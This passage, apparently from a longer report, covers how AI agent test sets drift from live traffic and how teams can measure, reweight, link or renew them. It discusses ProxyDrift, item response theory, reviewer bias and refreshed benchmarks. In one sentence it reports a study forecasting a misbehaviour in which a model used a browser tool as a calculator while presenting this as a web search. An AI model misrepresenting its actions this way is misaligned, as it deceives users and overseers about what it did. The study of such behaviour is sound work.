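A therefore stays ahead if $L$ is larger than $D\,(d_{\max}-d_{\min})$. For the shop's two agents, the differences run from 4 points in A's favour to 20 points in B's, a range of 24 points. With $D=0.35$, A needed a lead of more than 8.4 points to be sure of staying ahead, but its lead was only 1.3. If the range had been only 3 points, a lead of 1.1 would have been enough. A version that is better at every type of request scores higher under any mix of requests.

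Old tests are thus fairly safe for choosing between versions that differ by about the same amount on every type of request, but risky when one version is much better at something the test rarely covers. The condition applies only if the test includes every type of live request, the pass rates within each type still hold, and the answers are still correct. Small tests need a further margin to allow for chance.

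An unrepresentative test set can still catch regressions on old tasks. Order status still makes up a quarter of the shop's live requests after the change in traffic, so if an update breaks it, a drop on the old test is a real warning. This works as long as customers still make those requests and the test's answers and tools are up to date. A clean result is weaker evidence, because the update may have broken something the test doesn't cover.

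### How often does drift alone reverse a decision?

There is very little direct evidence that unrepresentative test sets have led to bad development decisions. The Claude Code and GPT-4o accounts show missing coverage, and Wang and colleagues measured a mismatch at one date. Outdated answers in BoolQ reversed the order of two models on time-sensitive questions, but no team is known to have chosen a model based on that result.

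Williams and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of changed requests from other errors. They had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its own time and from the time of an earlier model, GPT-5.2. The difference between the two misbehaviour rates shows the effect of the changed requests, because the model and the test environment stayed the same. They also compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies with its real ones, which shows the effect of an unrealistic environment.

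The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. In the worst case, the forecast was 21 times too low for a misbehaviour in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. With a perfectly realistic environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is not negligible, but the change in requests over the short time between two models mattered less than the flaws in the simulation. The study measured misbehaviour, not task success, and it doesn't report whether the changed requests would have altered a release decision.

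OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts based on WildChat, an older public collection of chatbot conversations, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts still identified the better of two models more often than chance. WildChat differs from ChatGPT traffic in its source as well as its age, so drift may explain only part of the gap.

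A convincing case of an old test leading developers to choose the wrong version would need the same grader to score the same two versions on that test and on a fresh sample from the same product, with a different winner on each. Schultzberg's analysis suggests one reason such cases are so hard to find. Once a company releases changes on test results alone, it stops measuring their effect on users, so it lacks the data that would show that the wrong version now scores higher on the test.

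## How can drift be measured?

A team can measure input drift by comparing recent live requests with older ones. If it uses the golden dataset in place of the older requests, the difference also includes any initial mismatch between the dataset and live traffic. To measure drift alone, the team needs a sample of live traffic from when it built the dataset. Suppose that device set-up accounts for 5% of the online shop's test cases and 35% of this month's requests. If it already accounted for 25% of live requests when the team built the dataset, only 10 of the 30 percentage points are drift, and the other 20 are initial mismatch.

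Neither comparison shows how many requests the agent gets wrong. To measure that, someone has to check its answers to a sample of live requests, and differences between reviewers' judgments can be larger than changes in the agent's performance.

### Comparing old and new requests

A two-sample test checks whether two samples could plausibly come from the same distribution. Such tests work well when each case is a single number, but poorly on raw images or text. In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton therefore reduced each input to a category or a few numbers, then tested whether these differed between the old and new samples.

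The simplest way to do this with an agent's requests is to sort them into types and compare each type's share, as in the ChatGPT data. The result is easy to interpret but misses changes within a type.

A team can also compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Let $k(x,x')$ be the similarity of two requests' embeddings. Then

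$$\text{MMD}^2=\overline{k}(\text{old},\text{old})+\overline{k}(\text{new},\text{new})-2\,\overline{k}(\text{old},\text{new})$$

where each bar is an average over pairs of different requests. If nothing has changed, an old request and a new one are on average as similar as two old ones, and the result is near zero. To find out whether a larger value could be chance, the team shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and recalculates it.

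To test for drift, developers can train a classifier to tell old requests from new ones and see whether it does better than guessing, as Haimes and colleagues did with their rebuilt TruthfulQA questions. The classifier also picks out the most unusual new requests for the developers to read.

Rabanser and colleagues tried many combinations of these steps on two collections of small images, which they altered by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing part of a category. The best method compared the probabilities that an existing image classifier gave to each category. The table shows the percentage of shifts detected:

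| New images examined | Best method, all shifts | Best method, large shifts | Best method, small shifts | Old-or-new classifier, all shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47 | 82 | 14 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 96 | 40 | 51 |
| 10,000 | 79 | 100 | 54 | 67 |

These were artificial changes to images, so the percentages won't carry over to text. But a shop with a few hundred requests a week will probably also notice large shifts and miss many small ones.

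Comparing one property at a time can miss a change in how properties combine. Suppose 30% of the shop's requests are in Spanish and 30% are about refunds, and both shares stay the same while Spanish refund requests rise from 9% to 20% of the total. If the agent passes 40% of those and 90% of everything else, its overall pass rate falls by 5.5 percentage points.

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) compared drift tests on a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, after inserting artificial drift in known places. When the drift was strong, a fast version of MMD that considers all columns together detected 80.4% of it, with 3.2% false alarms. A test that examined each column separately raised an alarm everywhere, with or without drift, because columns that resembled identification numbers differed between samples as a result of how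 the team had drawn them. Order numbers could cause the same problem in a shop's data. When the drift affected less than 0.6% of rows, even the better methods were unreliable.

### When a difference does no harm

With enough data, a statistical test can detect a difference too small to matter. If order status rises from 50% to 51% of requests, the change is statistically significant at the 5% level with samples of 20,000 requests from each period. But agent A's pass rates on different types of request differ by at most 46 points, so this shift can change its overall pass rate by at most 0.46 points.

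A difference between samples can be easy to detect and still not reduce accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues split photographs of objects by camera angle, putting half of the rotation in the old sample and half in the new one. Their tests easily detected the difference, but the image classifier was just as accurate on both samples. They also found a significant difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits that people had assumed were split at random. The sixes in the training images lean slightly to the right, but this didn't reduce accuracy either.

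To find out whether a shift is harmful, they suggest labelling the cases that the old-or-new classifier most confidently considers new, and checking the model's accuracy on those. In their experiments, this meant labelling only 0.1% to 1% of the sample. The method can find problems quickly, but accuracy on these cases is a poor estimate of overall accuracy because they may be much harder than the rest. It can also miss answer drift, because the requests may stay the same.

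In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) looked for a link between how far real user requests shift and how much LLM performance suffers. They used WildChat conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 and measured shift with MAUVE, which compares embeddings and gives a value near 1 for similar sets and near 0 for very different ones. MAUVE averaged 0.54 between requests from different times and 0.05 between requests from different places, such as California and Tokyo. A change in where users live could therefore matter more to a team than a year of drift.

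They then trained small models on one set of requests, tested them on a different set, and compared their answers with those of models trained on requests that matched the test set. GPT-4o judged the answers and preferred the matching model's in 73% of comparisons on average. Seegmiller and Preum describe this as a large drop in performance, but a model can lose most comparisons by small margins. For requests from different times, the embedding distance and the share of losses both grew as the gap in time widened, so the distance seems to be related to the loss in performance. However, the study examined outdated training data, not outdated test sets.

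### How ProxyDrift scores a test set

*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, published by Microsoft researchers in August 2026, describes ProxyDrift, a system that compares test sets with traffic that developers can't read. It monitors an assistant in Microsoft's office software, which has hundreds of millions of users.

After each session, a language model inside the protected system labels the request on 17 dimensions, including what the user wants, the subject, the tone and the expected output. The system measures four more dimensions directly, such as the request's length and language. Only the labels leave the protected system. Each day the system calculates the share of requests with each label, which developers can compare with the shares in a test set.

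For each dimension, ProxyDrift calculates the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for sets with no category in common. If $p_k$ is the share of category $k$ in the test, $q_k$ its share of live traffic and $m_k$ the average of the two, the distance is

$$d=\sqrt{\frac12\sum_k p_k\log_2\frac{p_k}{m_k}+\frac12\sum_k q_k\log_2\frac{q_k}{m_k}}$$

Microsoft chose this measure because it increases sharply when a category is missing from one of the two distributions being compared. With two categories, the distance is 0.04 if one category's share rises from 50% to 55%, but 0.16 if it rises from 0% to 5%. The simpler distance $D$ is 0.05 in both cases. The extra sensitivity is useful for a test set because a set with no cases of some type provides no evidence about that type.

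The shop's test has shares of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% for its four types of request, and live traffic has 25%, 20%, 20% and 35%. The distance is 0.363, a number that means little by itself. ProxyDrift therefore compares it with chance. It shuffles the test's shares among the categories 50,000 times, calculates the average distance $\bar d$ to live traffic, and converts the result into an alignment score:

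$$a=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{d}{\bar d}\right)$$

The shop's four shares can be assigned to the four types in only 24 ways, with an average distance from live traffic of 0.316. The actual distance is larger, so a random assignment would match live traffic better on average, and the alignment score is 0.

This correction has two weaknesses. The score can't fall below 0, so the shop would not see its test set get worse after that. The score can also be far too low when the shares are nearly equal. Suppose a test has 25% of its cases in each of four categories, and live traffic has 26%, 25%, 25% and 24%. The distance is only 0.012, but shuffling the test's four equal shares changes nothing, so $d=\bar d$ and the alignment score is again 0. Developers should therefore look at the distance as well as the score.

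Finally, ProxyDrift combines the dimensions into a weighted average. Experts set the weights, because a change in what users want matters more than a change in how formally they write. The system then reduces the weight of dimensions that largely repeat others. For example, if a request's word count provides 90% of the information in its character count, character count keeps only 28% of its weight. The team calls a total below one third bad and one of at least two thirds good.

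User feedback could help set the weights. In 5,293 rated interactions, only seven of the 21 dimensions were reliably linked to satisfaction, including the type of task, the subject and the user's emotion. A shift in one of the other 14 may well be harmless.

### Did the old Excel test inflate scores?

Microsoft used ProxyDrift to compare a hand-made test set for creating Excel spreadsheets with a week of live traffic from April 2026. The test set's alignment score was 0.284. The team also used a program to generate about 1,000 new sets of labels with the same statistics as live traffic, and these scored 0.917. A language model can turn each set of labels into a written request.

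The assistant did worse on the generated requests. Its mean accuracy rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.29 on the old set to 3.71 on the new one. Its reliability rating fell from 3.85 to 3.44, and ratings across all five criteria fell by about 0.3 on average. The researchers conclude that ordinary test sets systematically inflate scores.

The low alignment score is good evidence that the old set did not represent live traffic, but it does not show how much of the difference came from drift. The developers had built the set over the product's lifetime to cover its functions, not to match how often people used them, so part of the mismatch must have existed from the start. Comparing the old set with traffic from when it was created would separate this original mismatch from drift, if Microsoft has labels from that time.

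The generated set was almost guaranteed a high score because the program drew its labels from the same live statistics that the alignment score uses. Even a simpler program that chose each label independently scored 0.897, although it could produce odd combinations such as a legal document in a casual tone. A better test would compare the generated set with traffic from a later week.

The alignment score also appears to describe the generated labels rather than the requests written from them. These can differ, because when the team relabelled requests that a model had written from labels, the new labels did not fully match the originals. The requests also don't read quite like real ones. A language model given a list of typical signs of artificial text could tell human requests from generated ones 65% of the time, compared with 54% without the list, which is about the same as guessing.

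The lower ratings are the weakest evidence for inflation, because a language model assigned them. The assistant may have scored lower because the new set had a more realistic mix of tasks, because the generated requests were vaguer or harder than real ones, or because the grader reacted to their style. To show that the old set inflated scores, the team would need to collect human ratings of the assistant's work on real requests and find that they were closer to 3.71 than to 4.29.

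### Comparing difficulty

Two sets of requests can have the same mix of types but differ in difficulty. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, measured this for 25 public benchmarks. They estimated each item's difficulty from the results of many models, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model $j$ an ability $\theta_j$ and each item $i$ a difficulty $b_i$, chosen so that the probability of a correct answer is

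$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-b_i)}}$$

An item that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty score. The researchers converted these scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that items would have to move along the scale to match a target distribution.

The Wasserstein distance $W$ between the difficulty distributions of the benchmark and the target limits how misleading a comparison between two agents can be. If the difference between their pass rates changes by at most $L$ per unit of difficulty, then the lead on the benchmark differs from the lead on the target distribution by at most $L\times W$. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and one agent's lead shrinks steadily by 30 points between the easiest and hardest items, so that $L=0.3$. A distance of 0.10 could then change its average lead by at most 3 points, so an agent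 that leads by more than 3 points on the benchmark would also lead on the target distribution.

Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a distance of 0.10 or more from an even spread of difficulty, which Sun and colleagues chose as a neutral default target. The four that used results from AI agents, including small versions of SWE-bench and CORE-Bench, were all below 0.10. A distance of 0.10 is not evidence of drift or of a poor match with users, because users' requests may not be evenly spread in difficulty. Most of a shop's requests may be easy, for example, so a test with an even spread could be much too hard on average.

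To measure drift in difficulty, the shop would have to replace the even spread with the difficulty of its live requests. It could run several models of known ability on a sample of requests, check their answers and use the results to estimate each request's difficulty. The old and new requests must share one scale, because a general rise in difficulty could go undetected if each set had its own scale from 0 to 1.

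Small tests can also leave parts of the difficulty scale empty. The 50-task version of SWE-bench had no tasks in one stretch covering 15% of the scale. If an agent became better or worse only at tasks of that difficulty, its score might not change.

### Checking a sample of live answers

How many live answers the developers need to check depends on how precisely they want to know the pass rate. For a pass rate near $p$ and a margin of error $e$ at 95% confidence, they need about

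$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

cases. Agent A's live pass rate is about 76%, so a margin of 4 points takes about 440 cases. Halving the margin to 2 points would take four times as many. The number hardly depends on how much traffic the shop has, unless the sample is a large part of it.

The sample has to be random. Sampling only conversations that led to a complaint would give a pass rate that is much too low, and sampling only conversations that customers rated would represent only people who give ratings. If the developers know the current share of each type of request, they can sample each type in proportion to its share. They would then need only about 345 cases for the same margin, because the mix of types would no longer vary by chance.

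Detecting a change in the pass rate between two months takes more cases than measuring it in one month, because both monthly estimates contain error. With 440 cases in each month, the margin of error on the difference is almost 6 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 4 points, the developers would need about 1,800 cases a month. A sample of 440 would include about 154 device set-up cases, enough to measure the pass rate for device set-up to within 8 points.

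A larger sample reduces chance error, but it does not correct for a reviewer who is too strict. Zhang and Esposito (2026) show how serious this problem can be in *Reliability of AI Agents*, a study of Zara, an agent that conducts live job interviews by voice and video for the recruitment company micro1. From March to August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, roughly two weeks apart. They scored each interview in nine areas, such as response time, audio quality and conversation structure, and the average of these scores formed an overall index.

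One reviewer scored recordings in every batch, and a second joined in May. In the same batches, the second reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower on the index than the first's, where one standard deviation is the typical spread between interviews. Adjusted for reviewer differences, the agent's scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the five months. The raw average barely changed because the stricter reviewer joined while the agent was improving.

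The second reviewer was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than the first on response time but only 0.13 stricter on conversation structure, and reported fewer critical failures, so adding a constant to the second reviewer's scores would not have corrected the differences. Zhang and Esposito could adjust the scores area by area because both reviewers had scored recordings from the same batches. But if both had gradually become more lenient, the agent would have seemed to improve.

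The shop's developers can protect themselves by having at least one reviewer work on all the batches and by having two people review part of each batch. Likewise, when they switch to a new version of the grading model, they should have both versions grade the same cases before comparing new scores with old ones.

### How often should a team evaluate?

Zhang and Esposito also estimated how quickly an evaluation goes out of date. In their model, the agent's true reliability moves up or down at random, with a variance of $q$ per week. If the variance of the estimate just after an evaluation is $P$, it grows to $P+qs$ after $s$ weeks. The evaluation stops being informative about a change of size $\Delta$ when the uncertainty is as large as that change, which happens after

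$$s=\frac{\Delta^2-P}{q}$$

weeks. For $\Delta$ they used 0.20 standard deviations, the largest change they saw around any update to the agent. Apart from the weeks with updates, the index typically moved by 0.086 standard deviations a week, so $q$ is about 0.0074. Their forecasts imply that $P$ was about 0.003. The result is about five weeks.

This estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from one to 21 weeks. It also depends heavily on one sudden improvement in late May whose cause is not in the company's records. Without that improvement and the three updates, the estimated drift is zero. A model of gradual random movement therefore poorly describes an agent that changed in a few jumps, and five weeks is not a reliable rule for other teams.

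The estimate covers changes in the agent as well as in traffic, so it also isn't the useful life of a golden dataset. The supplier of the underlying model may have updated it without changing its name, or micro1 may have changed settings outside its code records. The candidates changed too. Software jobs rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and referrals fell from 79% of applicants for April's job postings to 44% for August's.

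Support tickets are consistent with the reviewers' judgment that the agent improved. The ratio of tickets about interviews to tickets about technical problems fell by about 10% a month, but only because technical tickets increased, as the number of interview tickets did not fall.

Neither Esposito nor Zhang is independent of micro1. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) lists Esposito as micro1's chief economist, which a Tech Policy Press profile confirms, and Zhang as affiliated with Harvard University. Both also wrote *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) with micro1's founder and chief executive. The company recruits people for AI training, so it may benefit if other companies pay for more human evaluation. However, the study reports unexplained changes and a temporary rise in critical failures, and it does not claim that the evaluations caused the improvement.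 The finding about reviewers is better supported than the five-week estimate, because the second reviewer gave lower scores in all nine batches they shared.

The study's formula for how often to evaluate is more useful to other teams than its estimate for Zara. Let $c$ be the cost of one evaluation and $h$ the number of weeks between evaluations, so that evaluating costs $c/h$ a week. Waiting longer saves money but leaves the team with an older estimate, and decisions based on it become worse. If this loss is $\kappa$ per week for each unit of variance, the part that comes from drift averages $\kappa qh/2$ a week. The total cost is lowest at

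$$h^*=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{\kappa q}}$$

Suppose checking 440 answers costs the shop €800. The agent's pass rate typically drifts by 2 points a week, so $q=4$, and an estimate that is off by 2 points costs €100 a week in bad decisions, so $\kappa=25$. The shop should then evaluate every four weeks, or every two weeks if the typical drift doubled to 4 points a week.

The formula ignores the sampling error in each evaluation, but including it would only shorten the four-week interval to 3.9 weeks. A larger problem is that few teams know $\kappa$, and Zhang and Esposito did not have the figures to calculate the best interval for micro1. A team can estimate $q$ from its own repeated evaluations, but should schedule an extra evaluation after any known change, such as a new product or a model update.

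The formula also assumes that the team can act on what it learns. Micro1 had new results about every two weeks but updated the live agent only three times in five months, so evaluating more often might have made little difference.

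## How can a test set be renewed without losing comparison with the past?

A team that renews its test set can keep up with what users ask, but a change in the score may then come from the new cases and not from the agent. SWE-rebench, a coding test from the cloud company Nebius, shows how large such a change can be. Nebius' *SWE-rebench* describes frequent updates with tasks from live software projects and a fixed agent setup, which should make the results depend mainly on the model. The news site AI-Radar published results on the 48 new tasks of the January 2026 edition, and AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* gives those for the 57 tasks of the February edition (figures are percentages of tasks solved):

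| Model | January | February |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 51.0 | 64.4 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0 | 54.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6 | 54.6 |

The named models were the same in both months, yet their scores rose by 13 to 21 points. The February tasks may have been easier. Chance may also have contributed, since the margin of error on a difference between two sets of about 50 tasks is roughly 19 points. AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* reports that the update also replaced a limit of 80 steps per task with a limit on how much text the model could work with at once. Someone who saw only GLM-5's two scores could have concluded that the model itself had become much better. Subtracting a constant from the February scores wouldn't make them comparable with the earlier ones, because GLM-5 gained 7 points more than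 Claude Opus 4.6.

### Reweighting the old cases

The remedy that takes the least work is to keep the old cases and weight each type of request by its current share of live traffic. If the team has stored the result of every case, it can recalculate the scores of past versions with the new weights, without rerunning those versions.

The cost is precision. Suppose the online shop's old set has 400 cases: 200 about order status, 120 about returns, 60 product questions and 20 about device set-up. Live traffic has since moved to 25%, 20%, 20% and 35%. The 20 set-up cases now carry 35% of the weight, and each counts 14 times as much as an order-status case. With $n_k$ cases of type $k$ and a live share of $q_k$, the *effective sample size* is

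$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_k q_k^2/n_k}\approx 134$$

This is the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision if results varied equally within every type.

Agent A does slightly worse than this because it passes only half of the set-up cases, and results vary most at a pass rate of 50%. Its plain score is 90.1%, give or take 2.7 points, and its reweighted score is 75.9%, give or take 8. Agent B's reweighted score is 81.9%, but its 6-point lead could be chance. Over 90% of the variance in agent A's reweighted score comes from the 20 set-up cases, so the shop should write more of those. Adding 120 set-up cases would cut the margin to 3.7 points, whereas adding 120 order-status cases would hardly change it.

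Reweighting can't correct for types of request that the old set lacks. If trade-ins of old phones now make up 10% of requests and the test has none, the live pass rate could lie anywhere within a 10-point range, even if the pass rate on all other requests is known exactly. Reweighting also leaves the old answers and wording unchanged, so it corrects only for changes in how common each type of request is.

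### Linking an old set to a new one

If the team writes a new test set, it can run the same version of the agent on both the old and new sets. Suppose version 7 scored 90% on the January set and version 8 scored 84% on the July set. The team then runs version 7 on the July set and gets 78%. Version 8 is therefore 6 points better on the new cases, and the apparent decline came from the July set being 12 points harder for version 7.

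This doubles some of the testing and requires a working copy of the old version. The 12 points also can't be used to convert other versions' scores. Agent A's pass rate falls by 14.2 points between the shop's old and new mixes of requests. If the developers subtracted the same amount from agent B's old score of 88.8%, they would predict 74.6% on the new mix, but the true figure is 81.9%. Running every version that still matters on the new set is safer than converting its old score.

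Examination boards have a similar problem when they write a new paper each year, because a lower average may mean a harder paper or weaker candidates. One solution, a form of *equating*, is to put some of the same questions, called *anchor items*, in both years' papers. Results on the anchors show how the two groups of candidates differ, so the board can adjust the scores for the difficulty of the remaining questions.

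A team can do the same if it can no longer run the old version. Suppose the January and July sets have 300 cases each and share 100 anchors:

| | Anchors | Other 200 cases | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, January set | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Version 2, July set | 88% | 73% | 78% |

The overall score fell by 2 points, but version 2 scored 8 points higher on the anchors. If version 2 would also have scored 88% on January's other cases, July's new cases are 15 points harder.

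That conclusion depends on the quality of the anchors. If the developers tuned version 2 on them and 6 of the 8 points come from that exposure, the agent improved by only 2 points and the new cases are 9 points harder, not 15. Outdated anchors can cause the opposite error. Suppose eight of them concern the shop's old return window, version 1 passed them all in January, and version 2 fails them because it follows the new rule. Version 2 would score 88% with a corrected answer key, but it scores 80% with the old one and so appears not to have improved.

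The developers should therefore keep anchors secret and check their answers regularly. Anchors should also cover the main types of request, since 100 easy questions about parcels are a poor measure of progress on device set-up. An anchor that suddenly becomes much easier than the others may have leaked, and one that becomes much harder may have an outdated answer or depend on a tool that has changed. The developers should inspect such anchors before using them in the comparison.

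Chance also affects the measured gain. If version 2 passes 12 anchors that version 1 failed and fails 4 that version 1 passed, the gain is 8 points, with a margin of error of nearly 8 points. The uncertainty grows when a team links several sets in a row. With an independent error of 3 points per link, the error after four links is 6 points ($3\sqrt4$). If a team replaces a quarter of its cases every three months, neighbouring sets share plenty of anchors, but after a year the first and last sets share none.

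### Running only part of the old test

A team can reduce the time it takes to run two sets by using only part of the old one. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) tested this on an agent that answers questions about data and has tens of thousands of monthly users. A full run of the agent's 519-question test takes about three hours. The study used results from 574 runs over 52 days, the first 287 to choose questions and the other 287 to check the choice.

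To build a subset of 200 questions, they estimated each question's difficulty with item response theory, sorted the questions by difficulty and divided them into 200 groups. They kept the question closest to the middle of each group and weighted it by the group's size. The subset's weighted score differed from the full score by an average of 1.4 points, compared with 1.8 for 200 random questions. The subset also ranked runs much as the full test did, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Based on another standard measure of agreement, it put about 7% of pairs of runs in the wrong order, so it is less reliable for deciding between two similar versions.

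A more complex method, which chose each question based on the answers so far, reduced the average error to 1.0 point. The company still adopted fixed subsets because they are simpler to run and every version answers the same questions. Reusing old verdicts for questions with stable results did worse, with an average error of 1.5 points even when the agent still had to answer 69% of the questions. A stored verdict also can't show that the latest change broke something that used to work.

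The fixed subset had an average error of 1.5 points on 299 runs of agents from five other families. A subset built from a single day's 14 runs was about as accurate as one built from four weeks of runs. She and Lin suggest that the agent was fairly mature and changed little from day to day. They recommend rebuilding the subset after major changes to the agent or lasting changes in the results, and running the full test periodically to measure the error.

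These results support reusing a subset for several weeks, but they don't show that the full test matched live traffic. The company's analysts wrote the questions, and the study measured only how well the subset reproduced the full score. If the full test is outdated, a subset that reproduces its score exactly is outdated too. The study also didn't measure how often a subset misses a regression, which a team would need to know before using it to approve releases.

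### Public tests with regular updates

Several public benchmarks get new items on a schedule, mainly to stay ahead of models' training data:

| Test | Source of new items | Planned updates |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | Recent datasets, research papers, news and film synopses | Monthly at first, later a full refresh every six months |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | Repeated releases |
| SWE-rebench | GitHub issues and their fixes | Monthly at first, later in larger batches |
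| SWE-bench-Live | GitHub issues and their fixes | Monthly |
| ArxivRoll | New research papers | Every six months |

LiveBench's developers planned in June 2024 to add questions every month. The UK AI Security Institute's *LiveBench* describes a slower schedule and adds that the developers delay publishing the newest questions. The research group Epoch AI notes that each release has a fixed set of tasks and grading rules. Scores from the same release are therefore comparable, but a model's scores on two releases are not, unless someone links them.

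LiveCodeBench kept its name after its updates stopped. The systems-analysis.ru wiki article *LiveCodeBench* reports that in July 2026 the latest release still ended with problems from April 2025. If a model's training data runs later than that, the public set contains no problems from after the model's cutoff.

The releases are also cumulative. The latest has 1,055 problems, only 175 of them new. A model that solved 90% of the 880 older problems and 60% of the new ones would score 85% overall, so most of the drop would not show in the total. The project also labels each new batch separately, so "v5" means only the fifth batch, while "release_v5" means all batches through the fifth. A LiveCodeBench score is therefore hard to interpret without a version and a date range.

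SWE-rebench was still active in mid-2026. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* describes an update with 110 tasks from March, April and part of May, and a switch to larger batches. The larger batch reduces the margin of error on a single score from about 14 points with 48 tasks to about 9. In June, Andriushchenko (2026) published 860 tasks in *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard*, sorted by month and with ready-made environments, so anyone can run a new model on January's tasks to compare it with an old one. However, those tasks are now public, and later models may have been trained on them, which would make the comparison unreliable. Running the old model on new tasks avoids this problem, as long as its supplier still offers it.

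It is less clear whether the main set of SWE-bench-Live still receives its monthly updates. The project's site, SWE-bench-Live (2025), lists no update after June 2025, when the set grew from 1,319 to 1,565 tasks. The code repository, Microsoft's *SWE-bench-Live*, has a news item from 2026, so work on the project has continued, but the monthly updates may not have.

ArxivRoll, from Liang and colleagues, is a test renewed every six months. When their program generated one edition 32 times from the same papers, a model's accuracy typically varied by less than a point. The program's random choices therefore add little noise, but editions made from different papers can still differ in difficulty. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of overstated scores can be compared between editions only if it uses ranks and the group of models stays the same. However, ranks don't show improvement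 that all the models share equally.

All five tests reduce contamination, but none samples its items from the requests that users send to an AI product. New contest problems and research papers are no closer than old ones to what a shop's customers ask. The two GitHub tests follow changes in software projects, but their tasks still start from issues that people wrote for other programmers. Cursor's internal test, which takes tasks from its engineers' real sessions, is closer to what a product team needs. The shop should likewise start its renewed set from its own customers' requests, because copying a public benchmark's schedule would give it new questions that might not reflect what those customers ask.

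### When to retire a test

Haimes and colleagues propose that developers of public benchmarks withhold some of the items from the start, regularly compare models' scores on the public and private parts, and retire the benchmark once they measure statistically significant inflation. Because both parts come from the same original set, nobody has to build a retro-holdout later. Haimes and colleagues acknowledge that this puts a considerable burden on the benchmark's maintainers, and they knew of no platform that made such comparisons easy.

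Statistical significance alone is a poor criterion for retiring a benchmark. With 200 public and 200 private cases, if a model scores 90% on the public cases and 84% on the private ones, its score is inflated by 6 points, but the margin of error is 6.6 points, so the benchmark would stay in use. With 100,000 cases in each part, an inflation of half a point would be enough to retire it. Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, twelve monthly checks have a 46% chance of producing at least one.

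A better rule would set a tolerable amount of inflation in advance, say 3 points, and retire the test when the whole margin of error around the estimated inflation is above that limit, with an allowance for repeated checks. This rule would still detect only exposure, so a test with no inflation may need replacing because its answers are wrong or its tasks no longer match what users do.

A test can also become too easy to be useful. Vals AI, a company that compares models, says it no longer runs *LiveCodeBench* on new models because performance has saturated. On September 1, 2026, the top three scores were between 89.5% and 90.5%. Vals AI has kept the old results online, which is good practice for a product team too. A retired set is no longer used to make decisions, but its stored results still allow comparisons between old versions.

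### Do private tests match users' needs better?

Keeping a test private protects it from exposure, but a private test can still measure the wrong things. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explores this in a simulation of the AI market. Over 40 monthly rounds, six simulated companies develop models and an evaluator publishes scores on a set of benchmarks that grows to 13. Funders, a regulator, the media and 51 groups of consumers react. Depending on the run, either language models or simple rules make the decisions for the companies, funders and regulator.

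Each simulated AI model has a level of skill in six areas, including reasoning, knowledge and safety. A benchmark score is a weighted average of these skills plus noise, and consumers' satisfaction is an average weighted by their needs. The researchers measured the gap between the score and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs best match the benchmark. When they replaced public tests with private ones, the gap shrank on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened on three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gaps on these three widened in all ten runs with language models.

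This happens because the simulation gives the private test somewhat different weights from the public test, so the two measure slightly different mixes of skills. The clinical benchmark mainly measures knowledge, but its private version weights reasoning more heavily, and the simulated companies are stronger in reasoning. Suppose a model has a skill of 50 in knowledge and 70 in reasoning. With weights of 65% and 35%, it scores 57. With equal weights it scores 60, although it is no more useful to a doctor. If satisfaction stays at 50, the gap between score and satisfaction grows from 7 points to 10.

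Dave and colleagues also simulated private tests with exactly the same weights as the public ones. The consistent pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs. So the main result came from private tests measuring something different from their public counterparts, not from secrecy itself. The simulation also combines the effect of memorised answers with other differences between public and private tests in the change in weights.

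The researchers chose many of the benchmark weights by hand. When they added a test of specialist knowledge at the start, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the rule-based runs. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses rather than a forecast of any real market. As with the rebuilt ImageNet test, the practical lesson for a team with a private holdout is to check that the holdout matches the set it is compared with before treating a difference in scores as inflation.

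### Keeping a frozen set and a renewed sample

A team can keep a frozen test set to find regressions and draw a separate, renewed sample of live requests to estimate current performance.

The frozen set makes small changes visible because every version is tested on the same cases. If a new version fails eight cases that the old one passed and passes two that the old one failed, the score on 400 cases falls by only 1.5 points, but the developers can still read the eight cases and find out what broke. If each version were tested on its own random set of 400 cases, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 points at a pass rate near 90%, and the developers couldn't compare the versions case by case. The developers should remove a case from the frozen set if its answer is no longer correct, and recalculate the old scores without it.

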